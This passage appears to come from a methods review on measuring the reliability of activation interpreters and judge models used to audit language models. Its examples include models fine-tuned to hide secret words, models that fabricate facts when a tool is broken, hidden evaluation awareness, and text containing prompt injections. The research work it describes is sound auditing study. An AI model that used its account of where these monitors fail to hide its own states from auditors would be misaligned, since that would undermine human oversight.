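In most real audits, the correct answers are unknown, so researchers give each description to a *judge model*, another language model that rates the description or answers a question about it.

The simplest judge answers yes or no. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to decide whether each of 4.7 million NLA descriptions was about the threat under audit. The judge answered yes for between 1% and 30% of descriptions on three datasets, but for 68% to 86% on the fourth, Tensor Trust, which contains attempts to hijack a model. The model in that dataset has standing instructions to protect an access code, and a description of the model following them was enough for a yes. Descriptions from inside the attack text received fewer yes answers than those from outside it. The problem was the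 question, so even a consistent judge could have produced these results.

A rating gives more detail. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an NLA for accuracy, their judge used a scale from 1 to 9. Specific correct claims raised the rating, false claims lowered it a lot, and vague true statements barely raised it. Claims about the model's inner state had no effect because the judge couldn't check them. That rule is sensible for training, but it means the rating doesn't measure the accuracy of the claims that often interest an auditor most.

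In another test, their judge rated from 0 to 10 whether a description indicated that the target model had invented a fact. They counted ratings of 7 or more as a yes, which gave a false positive rate of about 1% on honest transcripts. This threshold discards information, because a 7 and a 10 both count as a yes while a 6 counts as a no.

Other judges split a description into single claims and check each one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used such a judge alongside two others:

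- A utility judge received the description and a question, but not the source text, and had to pick the right answer.
- A support judge received both texts and checked each claim in the description against the source.
- A writing judge received only the description and counted unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages.

They applied the utility judge and the support judge to the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The utility judge answered 79% to 86% of the classification questions correctly and picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The support judge rated 76% to 93% of the claims it checked as unsupported or contradicted. Descriptions can therefore be useful even when most of their checked claims fail, so a reliability coefficient for utility is weak evidence of the reliability of individual claims.

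The NLA's own reconstructor can also be used to score a claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changes one claim in a description to its opposite and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. This shows whether the reconstruction depends on the claim, but not whether the claim is true of the source text. An edit that accidentally changes more than the claim can inflate the result several times over.

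### The judge's own errors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and grade claims, and they acknowledge that it sometimes puts claims in the wrong category. They checked a different grader more closely, which decides whether a description shows awareness of being tested. Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this grader on 97% of them. The main difficulty was distinguishing descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format.

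How good 97% is depends on how many descriptions really show awareness. Suppose two graders each mislabel a random 3% of descriptions. If half of the descriptions show awareness, the graders' labels would correlate at .88. If only 5% do, the correlation falls to .59, because more than a third of each grader's positive labels are wrong.

There is some evidence that this grader does better than that on ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them showed awareness. A false-alarm rate of 1% per description would have flagged about 40% of ordinary transcripts. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

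*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for what two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned their labels independently, each at its usual rates. Two studies of false statements by language models show why this matters. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a judge and a human agreed on 21 of 24 items, or 87.5%, and kappa was only .59. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a judge and a second annotator agreed on 87.0% of 784 items, and kappa was .78. Working backwards from the formula, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 70% in the first study and 41% in the second.

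In a G study, the judge is another facet, like the raters in the study of disaster survivors. The researcher can have two or more judges score every description and estimate how much they disagree about particular descriptions. Running the same judge again is a poor substitute, especially at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and should repeat its mistakes. Lek and colleagues used a single model at temperature zero for all their judges, so the judge is a fixed facet in their scores.

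Changing the judge or rewording its instructions would expose errors specific to one judge, but it would not necessarily produce a good judge. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found it hard to get a judge model to correctly label oracle answers as good or bad, even with an explicit rubric.

### Vague and constant answers

An interpreter can score well by saying little. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the number of false claims fell, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. They then limited the penalty to a short final phase of training, and a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

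A vague description is true of many activations. If every description in a study amounts to "a text about a topic", a judge of accuracy will give nearly all of them the same high score. The interpreter that wrote them is consistent, but its generalizability coefficient is close to zero because the scores barely vary between activations.

Vague answers are a practical problem for activation oracles. In earlier safety tests, which Torrielli and colleagues discuss, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A judge classified 49.4% of one set of 77 answers about a model's reasoning as vague. When the testers asked an oracle to predict the results of arithmetic problems, it kept giving the same numbers, "10" and "12", whether the true result was 138 or −8369.

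Suppose an oracle answers "10" nine times out of ten and "12" otherwise, whatever the problem. Two of its answers match 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), whether they are to the same problem or to different ones. A researcher who compared only answers to the same problem could report this as good agreement. But every problem has the same universe score, 10.2, so both $E\rho^2$ and $\Phi$ are zero. Kappa is also zero, because chance alone would produce the same agreement.

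An oracle that always gives the same answer may still have extracted information from the activation, which can show up in the probabilities it assigns to each answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question. When asked whether the target model was being sycophantic (adapting its answer to please the user), one oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers then scored the same oracle by the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No", the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. This score gave an AUC of .83. The AUC is the chance that a random sycophantic case gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, so .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

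### Choosing from a list

Torrielli and colleagues extended this idea to the secret-word task. In their *forced choice* method, they insert the activations as usual, then compute the probability the oracle assigns to each of the twenty candidate words, instead of having it generate text freely. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and take the most probable word as the answer.

| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct in forced choice | Wrong free-text answers where forced choice finds the word |
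|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | .41 | .65 | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | .23 | .53 | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | .22 | .59 | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | .43 | .55 | 32% |

As the last column shows, 98% to 100% of wrong answers named none of the candidates. The oracle typically wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the improvement under forced choice to *surface form competition*. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so every generic word that would also be a fluent answer reduces the probability of the secret word. Forced choice excludes those generic words, and the oracle's accuracy was then far above chance, which means that it had information about the secret word that its free-text answers left out.

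Free-text answers test whether the oracle will produce a word unprompted, while forced-choice answers test whether it can pick the word from a list. These are different abilities, so a coefficient for one format shouldn't be reported as the reliability of the other.

The list also helps in a G study because it gives every activation a graded score on the same scale, such as the probability of "moon". However, an auditor must know the possible answers in advance. If the right answer isn't on the list, forced choice still returns one of the candidates.

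A judge can also choose between answers to a question using only a description. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give different answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. The judge chose between the two answers twice, once with the description of the right text and once with the description of its partner. The score was the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities it gave the correct answer. A description that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero, so getting just the topic right doesn't raise the score. The researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, in case the judge favoured one position.

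The score rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 during NLA training, but most of the score came from wrong descriptions misleading the judge. Late in training, the right description alone contributed at most 0.49, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct answer from .50 to about .82.

### Distances between descriptions

When descriptions are long and no list of answers exists, a researcher can compare whole texts. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, and descriptions with similar meanings usually get vectors that are close together. The distances between vectors are enough to estimate reliability, even though the individual coordinates mean little.

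Xu, Reiss and Cribben (2019), in *Generalized reliability based on distances*, developed the method for brain scans. Their *distance-based intraclass correlation* is

$$\mathrm{dbICC} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSD}_w}{\mathrm{MSD}_b}.$$

$\mathrm{MSD}_w$ is the mean squared distance between two measurements of the same object, and $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ is the mean squared distance between measurements of two different objects.

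The formula comes from ordinary scores. Let the objects' true scores have variance $\sigma^2_p$ and the errors variance $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$. Two measurements of one object differ only through their errors, so their squared difference averages $2\sigma^2_\varepsilon$. For different objects the average is $2\sigma^2_p + 2\sigma^2_\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$1 - \frac{2\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{2\sigma^2_p + 2\sigma^2_\varepsilon} = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\varepsilon},$$

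which is the classical reliability. The left side needs only squared differences, so Xu and colleagues replace them with squared distances between any kind of object. With ordinary straight-line distances between vectors, the result is the same ratio with the variances summed over all coordinates.

Suppose an interpreter describes each of 50 activations four times. That gives 300 pairs of descriptions of the same activation and 19,600 pairs of descriptions of different activations. If the mean squared distance is 0.20 for same-activation pairs and 0.50 for different-activation pairs, the dbICC is $1 - 0.20/0.50 = .60$. If the interpreter describes every activation in nearly the same way, the two distances are about equal and the dbICC is near zero, even if the repeated descriptions are very similar.

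The choice of pairs determines which errors the dbICC includes. If two descriptions of one activation differ only in their seed, the coefficient leaves out the effect of the template. If every pair, within and between activations, combines different templates, the coefficient includes both the template's general shift and its interaction with particular activations. The dbICC then corresponds to $\Phi$ for a single template.

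Xu and colleagues compute a confidence interval with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing objects at random with replacement and recalculating the coefficient each time. The same object can be drawn twice, and comparing it with its own copy would wrongly count as a comparison between different objects. Leaving out those pairs removes a downward bias. Even with this correction, the intervals were unreliable in simulations with 10 objects and four measurements per object. A study therefore needs enough different activations, even if it collects several descriptions of each.

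Like any scorer, the embedding model can make mistakes. It may place "an event at Cornell" very close to "an event at Loyola Chicago", even though an auditor may care only about the university. It may also place two descriptions far apart when they differ mainly in style. If the activations come from texts on very different topics, descriptions that identify only the topic could still produce a high dbICC. Xu and colleagues tried three distance measures on their brain scans and got similar coefficients. Researchers can check descriptions in the same way by repeating the analysis with a second embedding model.

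## How much does the wording of the question change the description?

With a rule for scoring descriptions, a researcher can change one facet at a time and measure how much the scores change. The wording is the easiest facet to change because a new template needs no new activations and usually no new training. Deciding which wordings belong to the facet is harder.

### Which rewordings count

A template is *admissible* if it asks for the same thing as the original. Any correct answer to one must be a correct answer to the other, and the new wording must not give the interpreter extra information about the answer. Take the question "What is the secret word in this text?", which Torrielli and colleagues put to their oracles:

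| Rewording | Admissible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Which word does this text keep secret?" | Yes | Same answer, new syntax |
| "Name the hidden word." | Yes | Same answer, phrased as an instruction |
| "The secret word in this text is" | Yes | Same answer, phrased as a sentence to complete |
| "What is this text about?" | No | A correct answer need not contain the word |
| "Is the secret word 'moon'?" | No | Supplies a candidate and asks for yes or no |
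| "What is the secret word? I think it's 'chair'." | No | Suggests an answer |
| "Which of these twenty words is the secret word?" | No | Lists the candidates, as forced choice does |

An inadmissible question can still be useful, but it measures something different and needs its own reliability coefficient. If the researcher pools it with the other templates, some of the variance between templates will come from differences in the questions' meaning, and the interpreter will look less reliable than it is.

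She can also make the opposite mistake and choose templates that are too similar. Suppose her five templates are the original question with and without a question mark, a capital letter and the word "please". The answers will probably hardly change, so the estimated error from templates will be close to zero, and she will conclude from the D study that one template is enough. That conclusion holds only for changes of punctuation and politeness, and doesn't cover an auditor who writes "Name the hidden word." A useful set of templates varies vocabulary and sentence form as much as the meaning allows.

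### Four paraphrases on six tasks

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whose knowledge a description reports, but it also tests rewordings of the question directly. In each of six tasks, the target model processed a short text that mentioned, for example, a country, a dish or an athlete. The interpreter then had to supply a related fact, such as the country's currency, the dish's country of origin or the athlete's sport.

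They compared Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation, with an interpreter fine-tuned on Pan and colleagues' LatentQA data, which receives the activations of every token in the text. All activations came from layer 15. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared in its first 20 tokens.

Claude wrote four paraphrases of the prompt for each task. Averaged over tasks and paraphrases, accuracy fell by 0.044 for the trained interpreter and by 0.014 for Patchscopes, which had much less accuracy to lose. In the paper's other tests at layer 15, the trained interpreter averaged about 0.61 over the six tasks and Patchscopes about 0.10. Relative to those averages, the trained interpreter lost about 7% of its correct answers and Patchscopes about 15%.

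The effect of wording also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Accuracy at naming a dish's country of origin fell by as much as 60% when the prompt became "The birthplace of x", where x marks the place of the activation. The trained interpreter's usual accuracy on this task at layer 15 was .30, so a 60% drop would lower it to about .12. Because this is one of 24 combinations of task and paraphrase, a drop of .18 changes the overall average by less than .01.

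Some of that drop may be due to a flawed paraphrase. The birthplace of paella is Valencia, but the task accepts only a country. One paraphrase for the product task is "The creator of x", which could be a person, but the correct answer is always a company. Because not all four paraphrases are clearly valid, the test may overstate the effect of wording alone.

However, these are net changes, so improvements on some tasks offset declines on others. Suppose one rewording lowers accuracy by .044 on all six tasks, while another lowers it by .244 on three tasks and raises it by .156 on the other three. Both lower average accuracy by .044, but the first has only a main effect. For the second, the estimated variance of the interaction between template and task is .024, compared with about .001 for the overall shift.

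Even on a single task, an interpreter's accuracy can stay the same when its answers change. If it gets 60 of 100 activations right with each of two templates, it may be right about the same 60 both times, or its answers may differ on as many as 80 activations. To estimate reliability, a researcher therefore needs the answer for every activation under every template.

Li and colleagues give such answers for one text, which ends with a mention of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin:

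| Prompt | Trained interpreter | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| "The official currency of x" | New Zealand fifty-cent coin | UAE dirham |
| "The monetary unit of x" | New Zealand dollar | A peso, then the US dollar |
| "The legal tender of x" | New Zealand fifty-cent coin | A multiple-choice question |
| "The national currency of x" | Fifty-cent coin | Philippine peso |
| "What is the official currency? x" | New Zealand dollar | Dominican peso |

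The trained interpreter gives the wrong currency with the original prompt and the right one with two of the four paraphrases. It connects the text with New Zealand every time, so agreement would be much higher if the answers were scored on the country instead of the currency. "Fifty-cent coin" is also a defensible answer to the question about legal tender. Patchscopes never mentions New Zealand, and its answer changes with every wording.

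Li and colleagues also wrote two adversarial prompts for each task, both suggesting a wrong answer. One hedges the suggestion with "I think" and "but I'm not sure", and the other states that the answer "must be" the wrong one. Accuracy fell much further than with the paraphrases, especially for the trained interpreter. In the New Zealand example, it rejected the tentative suggestion of the forint but answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel" when the prompt used "must be". Wrong suggestions succeeded more often for less common subjects, such as Ukraine, than for very common ones, such as the United States.

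These prompts don't belong in the template facet, because they add information. But they show a risk for auditors, whose questions often contain a suspicion. If an auditor asks about a hidden goal by name, the goal in the description may come from the question instead of the activation.

### Wordings outside the training data

Wording can matter even when the answer is easy to find. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model nearly always recommends walking. Jo took activations from 16 replies at the point where they recommend walking, so an oracle could succeed just by recovering the text. With the same activations and the same method of insertion, the oracle's success depended on the question:

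- "What answer is this model going to give?" got 2 of 16 right.
- "What is the model recommending?" got 7 of 16 right.
- "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" got 11 of 16 right.

The closed question about walking or driving is a different kind of test from the two open questions, because it names the options. The oracle is also biased towards "drive", which it output 19 out of 23 times when given activations from unrelated prompts. A reply of "walk" is therefore informative, but "drive" is only weak evidence. The two open questions are close to being admissible paraphrases of each other, and 16 replies are too few to be sure that their success rates differ. Even if the 2 successes with one wording are among the 7 with the other, an exact test on the five replies that changed gives a p-value of .06.

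Repeating the measurement would not have exposed the problem. Jo asked the least successful question separately about five tokens in each of the 16 replies, and for 10 replies the result was "no answer" on at least four of the five. An auditor could easily have taken this agreement as evidence that the activations contained no answer.

Jo conjectures that open questions about an upcoming answer are outside the oracle's training data, while questions with two options are close to it. This seems plausible because, apart from requests to predict nearby text, the only open questions Karvonen and colleagues used in training were about system prompts (for example, "What is the assistant's tone?").

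Jo advises running a positive control for every wording, meaning a case in which the activations are known to contain the answer. Without one, a failure could be due to the question. A researcher can use the same check to choose templates, by trying each on easy cases and dropping those that fail. She should do this on separate activations before the G study and report what she dropped. Dropping templates after seeing the results will make the coefficient too high.

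Better wording won't fix every problem. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) that the vague answers in earlier safety tests came up regardless of the question's type or phrasing.

When a question names the possible answers, their order is another part of the wording that shouldn't matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" with the options in both orders. The score is the difference between the logits for the two answers, averaged over the orders. If "evaluation" leads by 1.4 in one order and by 0.2 in the other, the score is 0.8. Because there are only two possible orders, using both removes this source of error completely, even if the effect of order varies between activations. Averaging over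 a sample of paraphrases only reduces the error from phrasing, because the sample can't include every paraphrase.

### Retraining for each prompt

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects of wording. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B to describe the features, or dictionary entries, of a sparse autoencoder. Their default prompt ends with "The target concept is:". Two variants replaced this ending, one rewrote the instruction to mention sparse autoencoders, and one asked for a specific label. A judge model then compared each description with a reference explanation.

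| Test set | Lowest agreement among the five prompts | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 features, ordinary standard for references | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| 1,000 features, stricter standard | 54.4% | 56.1% |
| 200 features from the start of the dictionary, stricter standard | 78.0% | 81.5% |

The widest range, 3.5 percentage points, amounts to seven features out of 200. No prompt was best on all three sets, so there is little sign that any of these wordings is better than the others.

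Meng and colleagues probably got different results from Li and colleagues mainly because they trained a separate interpreter for each prompt and then used it with that same prompt. Their result shows that an interpreter can learn the task equally well with several wordings, but not that one trained with one wording will work with another, which is what an auditor using an already trained oracle needs to know.

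Meng and colleagues also scored more leniently: their judge accepted synonyms, broader and narrower concepts, and strong associations, while Li and colleagues looked for the exact answer. That judge might have accepted "fifty-cent coin" for "New Zealand dollar". Finally, the percentages cover whole test sets, so a prompt could change many individual descriptions without changing the overall percentage. The results from Li and colleagues and from Jo are the better guide for someone about to use an existing interpreter.

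### The fixed prompt of an NLA

An NLA is an extreme case because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained its verbalizer with a single prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reproduces that prompt. It describes the model as "a meticulous AI researcher", asks for two or three snippets of text that describe the vector, and ends with "Please provide an explanation." Any other wording, even a paraphrase that a person would find equivalent, is outside the verbalizer's training.

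No published study appears to have tested the effect of rewording this prompt. Blasi Núñez and colleagues use the same prompt for every vector, but they test other departures from training, such as giving an NLA activations from fine-tuned copies of the model it was trained on. With lightly fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the NLA reconstructed the activations at least about as well as before. With Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more additional training, reconstruction was too poor for the NLA to be usable. NLAs can therefore work under some unfamiliar conditions and fail under others, and it is hard to predict whether they would work with a new wording.

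A fairly simple test would be to paraphrase the instructions, leave the activation's token and the requested format unchanged, and compare the fraction of variance explained. A clear fall would show that the new descriptions carry less of the information the reconstructor can use. If the fraction held steady, the researcher would still have to compare the claims in the descriptions, because two texts can disagree on details and still support equally good reconstructions. Until someone does this, the template of an NLA is a fixed facet with one condition, and a coefficient for NLA descriptions applies only to that prompt.

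Bazzani and Mossing used 32 phrasings in an NLA study, but they varied a later question, which asked Qwen3-8B to name an attribute of a document. They tested whether NLA descriptions reveal things that Qwen3-8B can't report from the text itself: the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. For each phrasing, Qwen3-8B answered once from the document and once from NLA descriptions of activations at several random points in it.

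For almost all of the 32 phrasings, the answers were more accurate with the descriptions than with the document, so the advantage is unlikely to come from one badly worded question. However, the NLA wrote its descriptions from its usual prompt before Qwen3-8B received any of the questions. In a G study, the phrasings would therefore be conditions of the facet for the judge's instructions, and the template facet would still have only one condition.

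## How much does it matter where the activation is taken from and where it is inserted?

After choosing a template, an auditor has to choose a source position in the target model and an insertion position in the interpreter. Both choices can change the description, but they have different roles in a G study.

Inserting a vector at a different slot or layer doesn't change what the vector contains. If the description changes, the instrument caused the change, so insertion position is a facet, like the template.

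Changing the source token or layer normally changes what is being measured, because the activation is a different vector and the target model may represent different things there. In the announcement of the Korean language event, the activations at "Cornell" and at "raise awareness" should get different descriptions.

The exception is a claim about a state that lasts for many tokens. For example, an auditor might claim that a model knew it was making up a licence number while writing it. The claim covers the whole number, so any of its tokens should be equally suitable for testing it, and source position becomes a facet. The tokens are nested within transcripts, as seeds are nested within activations.

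Confusing the two cases gives misleading coefficients. Suppose the interpreter is flawless, but the target model represents its secret at only one token in ten. Most descriptions would correctly omit the secret, and a study that treated the ten tokens as interchangeable would count real differences between activations as interpreter error. The opposite mistake is to take ten tokens from each of 20 made-up licence numbers and count them as 200 objects. The coefficient would then measure how well the interpreter distinguishes tokens, but the auditor's claim is about 20 states.

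### Accepting a correct answer from any layer

NLAs replace a token's embedding with the activation, and activation oracles add the activation at layer 1, so each method produces one description per attempt. Patchscopes has no trained insertion position, so researchers usually insert the activation at every layer of the interpreter in turn and count the attempt as a success if any output contains the right answer.

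Li and colleagues used this rule with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on their tests of related facts. They also report the accuracy with a single insertion layer:

| Fact to name | Right in any of 32 outputs | Right in one output |
|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | .31 | .11 |
| A dish's country | .21 | .09 |
| An athlete's position | .41 | .08 |
| An athlete's sport | .73 | .16 |
| A product's company | .32 | .07 |
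| A star's constellation | .28 | .06 |

The average falls from .38 to about .10. Some of this drop may come from the difference in source layers, since the first column averages over layers 1 to 15 and the second uses only layer 15.

The any-layer rule inflates success because it allows 32 guesses. If each output has a probability $p$ of containing the right answer by luck, and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one success is

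$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

This is .48 with $p$ = .02 and .81 with $p$ = .05. The actual inflation is smaller because outputs from neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it can still be large when there are few plausible answers.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of fictional people whose attributes had been shuffled, so that a name gave no clue to them. Under the any-layer rule, Patchscopes named the right favourite sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27% of the time, but the right food 0% of the time and the right drink 1%. The trained interpreter, which had only one attempt, reached 8% for sports and 1% for games. Li and colleagues suggest that there are so few common sports and board games that one of Patchscopes' many outputs is likely to be right by chance. When they replaced the attributes with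 invented ones, which no model could guess, Patchscopes scored zero in every category.

The rule also requires knowing the correct answer, and an auditor who doesn't know it has 32 outputs and no way to tell which one to believe. The any-layer score doesn't estimate a universe score either, because it is a maximum and a universe score is an average. The maximum rises with the number of layers even if no single layer is any better, so a 64-layer interpreter could score higher than a 32-layer one just by having more attempts.

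Researchers can avoid this by using separate examples to choose one insertion layer, or by reporting the average over layers. If they keep the any-layer rule, they should apply it to activations from unrelated texts to measure how often it succeeds by chance.

### Insertion span, mode and strength

Meng and colleagues tested several details of insertion with their interpreter for sparse autoencoder features. By default, they add a feature's direction to the last four tokens of the prompt at layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B. Let $r$ be the interpreter's own activation in one of those slots, $n$ the average length of its activations there, and $\hat v$ the direction scaled to length 1. The default *additive* mode and an alternative, *interpolation*, are

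$$r+\alpha n\hat v \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha n\hat v.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation in those slots. Interpolation also shrinks the interpreter's own activation by a fifth. The other insertion spans they tried were the words "The target concept is:", the template markers after those words, and both together. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement with the reference explanations, in percent, on the same three test sets as for the prompts:

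| What varied | 1,000 features, ordinary standard | 1,000 features, stricter standard | 200 features from the start of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four spans | 52.3–54.1 | 53.1–56.1 | 79.0–80.5 |
| Two modes, each at strengths 0.1 to 0.3 | 50.6–53.1 | 52.9–56.1 | 78.5–82.0 |
| Additive strength from 0.1 to 1 | 50.6–53.6 | 53.4–56.1 | 78.5–81.0 |
| Additive strength of 0.01 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 44.5 |

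Only the weakest insertion made a clear difference. With 1,000 features, a percentage near 54 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and Meng and colleagues trained each variant only once, so most of the other differences could be due to chance.

As with the prompts, each variant had its own separately trained interpreter, so the results don't show what happens when the insertion changes after training.

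Meng and colleagues also trained interpreters for four layers of the same model, with 12,000 examples each. Agreement on the first test set was 48% at layer 16, about 40% at layers 31 and 40, and 25% at layer 53 of 62. Meng and colleagues point out that a vector inserted late has fewer layers left to process it. But each interpreter's features came from the same layer where they were inserted, so the source and insertion layers changed together, as they did in the Patchscopes example about Diana.

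*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* tests already trained oracles with activations inserted at different strengths. The researchers set the steering coefficient $s$, normally 1, to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The oracle always took the most probable next token, so only the strength could change its answer. The researchers recorded the most common of the five answers and how often it came up.

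| Oracle | Most common answer correct | AUC of its frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | .76 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | .73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | .68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21% | .50 |

Combining the answers from the five strengths kept accuracy within one percentage point of accuracy at the normal strength. On three oracles, right answers were more stable than wrong ones, but on Gemma-2-9B, stability did not indicate whether an answer was right. The reported calibration error implies that the most common answer on Gemma-2-9B made up roughly 86% of the five answers on average but was correct only 21% of the time.

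Neither study changed a trained interpreter's insertion layer or slot. Until a study does, it is safest to treat both as fixed at their training values. These values differ between interpreters, so insertion position is usually nested within the interpreter facet.

### Which layer the activation comes from

The choice of source layer can decide whether an audit finds anything. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* reports that, on Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle named the secret word 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time, barely above chance, with activations from the middle layer. An auditor who tried only the middle layer, which works well on Qwen3-8B, could easily have concluded that the model had no secret.

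The researchers then tested every layer of the four target models, with 100 answers per layer:

| Target model | Layers in the model | Layers where the oracle can name the word | Best layer | Best of the three layers used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9 to 32 | 28 (50%) | 47% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 37 to 58 | 51 (38%) | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | about 10 to 21 | 13 (33%) | 28% |
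| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 31 to 59 | 40 (56%) | 53% |

Accuracy at a given layer also depends on the test. For layer 48 of Qwen3.6-27B, the study reports 41% in the comparison with the middle layer, 35% in this sweep, and 23% in the main experiment with all 6,000 samples. All three are far above the 6% at the middle layer.

Low accuracy could mean that the word isn't in the activations, or that the oracle can't read activations from that layer. The middle layer of Qwen3.6-27B is one of the three layers the oracle was trained on, so unfamiliarity with the layer is unlikely to explain low accuracy there. The oracles also do well at many layers they weren't trained on. It seems more likely that the target model doesn't yet represent the word at the middle layer in a form that an oracle can use.

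The best layer may also depend on the interpreter. On Qwen3-8B, the oracle was most accurate with activations from layers 22 to 30. Bazzani and Mossing applied an NLA to secret-word models from the same collection. For six of the twenty words, including "moon" and "snow", the NLA revealed the word more reliably from early layers than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. This isn't a clean comparison, because they selected those six words for showing this pattern and the NLA received one token's activation instead of ten. Still, it suggests that the results of a layer sweep with one interpreter may not hold for another.

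An auditor should choose the layer using separate examples, as she should for templates. With 100 answers per layer, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points, so the highest-scoring of several dozen layers will probably look better than it is. If she claims only that the model holds the word somewhere in its later layers, she can instead treat those layers as a facet and average over them.

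Bazzani and Mossing removed most of the choice of layer by training an NLA that receives a token's activations from layers 8 to 35 together, in 28 separate slots. It was better than the ordinary NLA at revealing the six words and did about as well or better on their other tests. Any measure of its reliability then applies to descriptions of all these activations together, instead of the activation at one layer.

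### Which tokens to describe

Describing every token of a long transcript is expensive, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. For a window of $w$ tokens ending at token $t$, the pooled activation is

$$\bar h^{(w)}(t)=\frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h(t-i)}{\lVert h(t-i)\rVert}.$$

Whether averaging activations over a window of tokens helps depends on how many of those tokens carry the information. In an average over 16 tokens, a signal present at only one token shrinks to a sixteenth of its size. Unrelated content that varies independently from token to token shrinks only to about a quarter, because random contributions partly cancel. Relative to that content, the single-token signal becomes about four times weaker, while a signal present at all 16 tokens becomes about four times stronger.

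Both cases occurred in their experiments. On the secret-word task, descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and pooling over wider windows steadily reduced success. In the second case, they gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the episodes in which it reliably made up the missing fact without admitting it. Descriptions from anywhere in the fabricated passage were about equally likely to indicate the fabrication. Widening the window therefore increased detection until the window was longer than the passage, and reduced it after that.

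In the fabrication task, source position qualifies as a facet. An auditor could describe the activations at several tokens separately and average the scores, which would divide the error from token choice by the number of tokens. Pooling the activations first takes only one description but gives no estimate of how much the tokens differ. For the secret word on Qwen3-8B, the auditor should fix the source position at the start of the assistant's turn and define the object accordingly.

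That rule doesn't hold for every model. Torrielli and colleagues, in their study of 4.7 million NLA descriptions, described every token of conversations with four other models, each fine-tuned to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The hidden word appeared in the descriptions of 14% to 27% of tokens, depending on the model. For Llama-3.3-70B, it appeared in the descriptions of 21% of the tokens in the user's message, before the model had begun to reply, and 15% of the tokens in the reply.

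Information about an attack is much more concentrated. Some of the conversations contained a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in data a model processes. Within the same user message, descriptions of tokens in the attacker's text were 13 to 66 times as likely to mention an embedded instruction as descriptions of the surrounding tokens.

An auditor with many tokens can repeat the any-layer mistake by accepting a claim that appears in any description. On Qwen2.5-7B, the secret-word conversations average 76 tokens. At the rates that Torrielli and colleagues report, describing all of them would produce the right word about 15 times, but also one of the two wrong words about 1.5 times. A rule that needs only one mention would therefore often accept a wrong word, while the share of descriptions that name each word separates them easily. Wrong words were much rarer on the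 other three models. (Whether true claims generally recur across tokens more often than false ones is a question about validity.)

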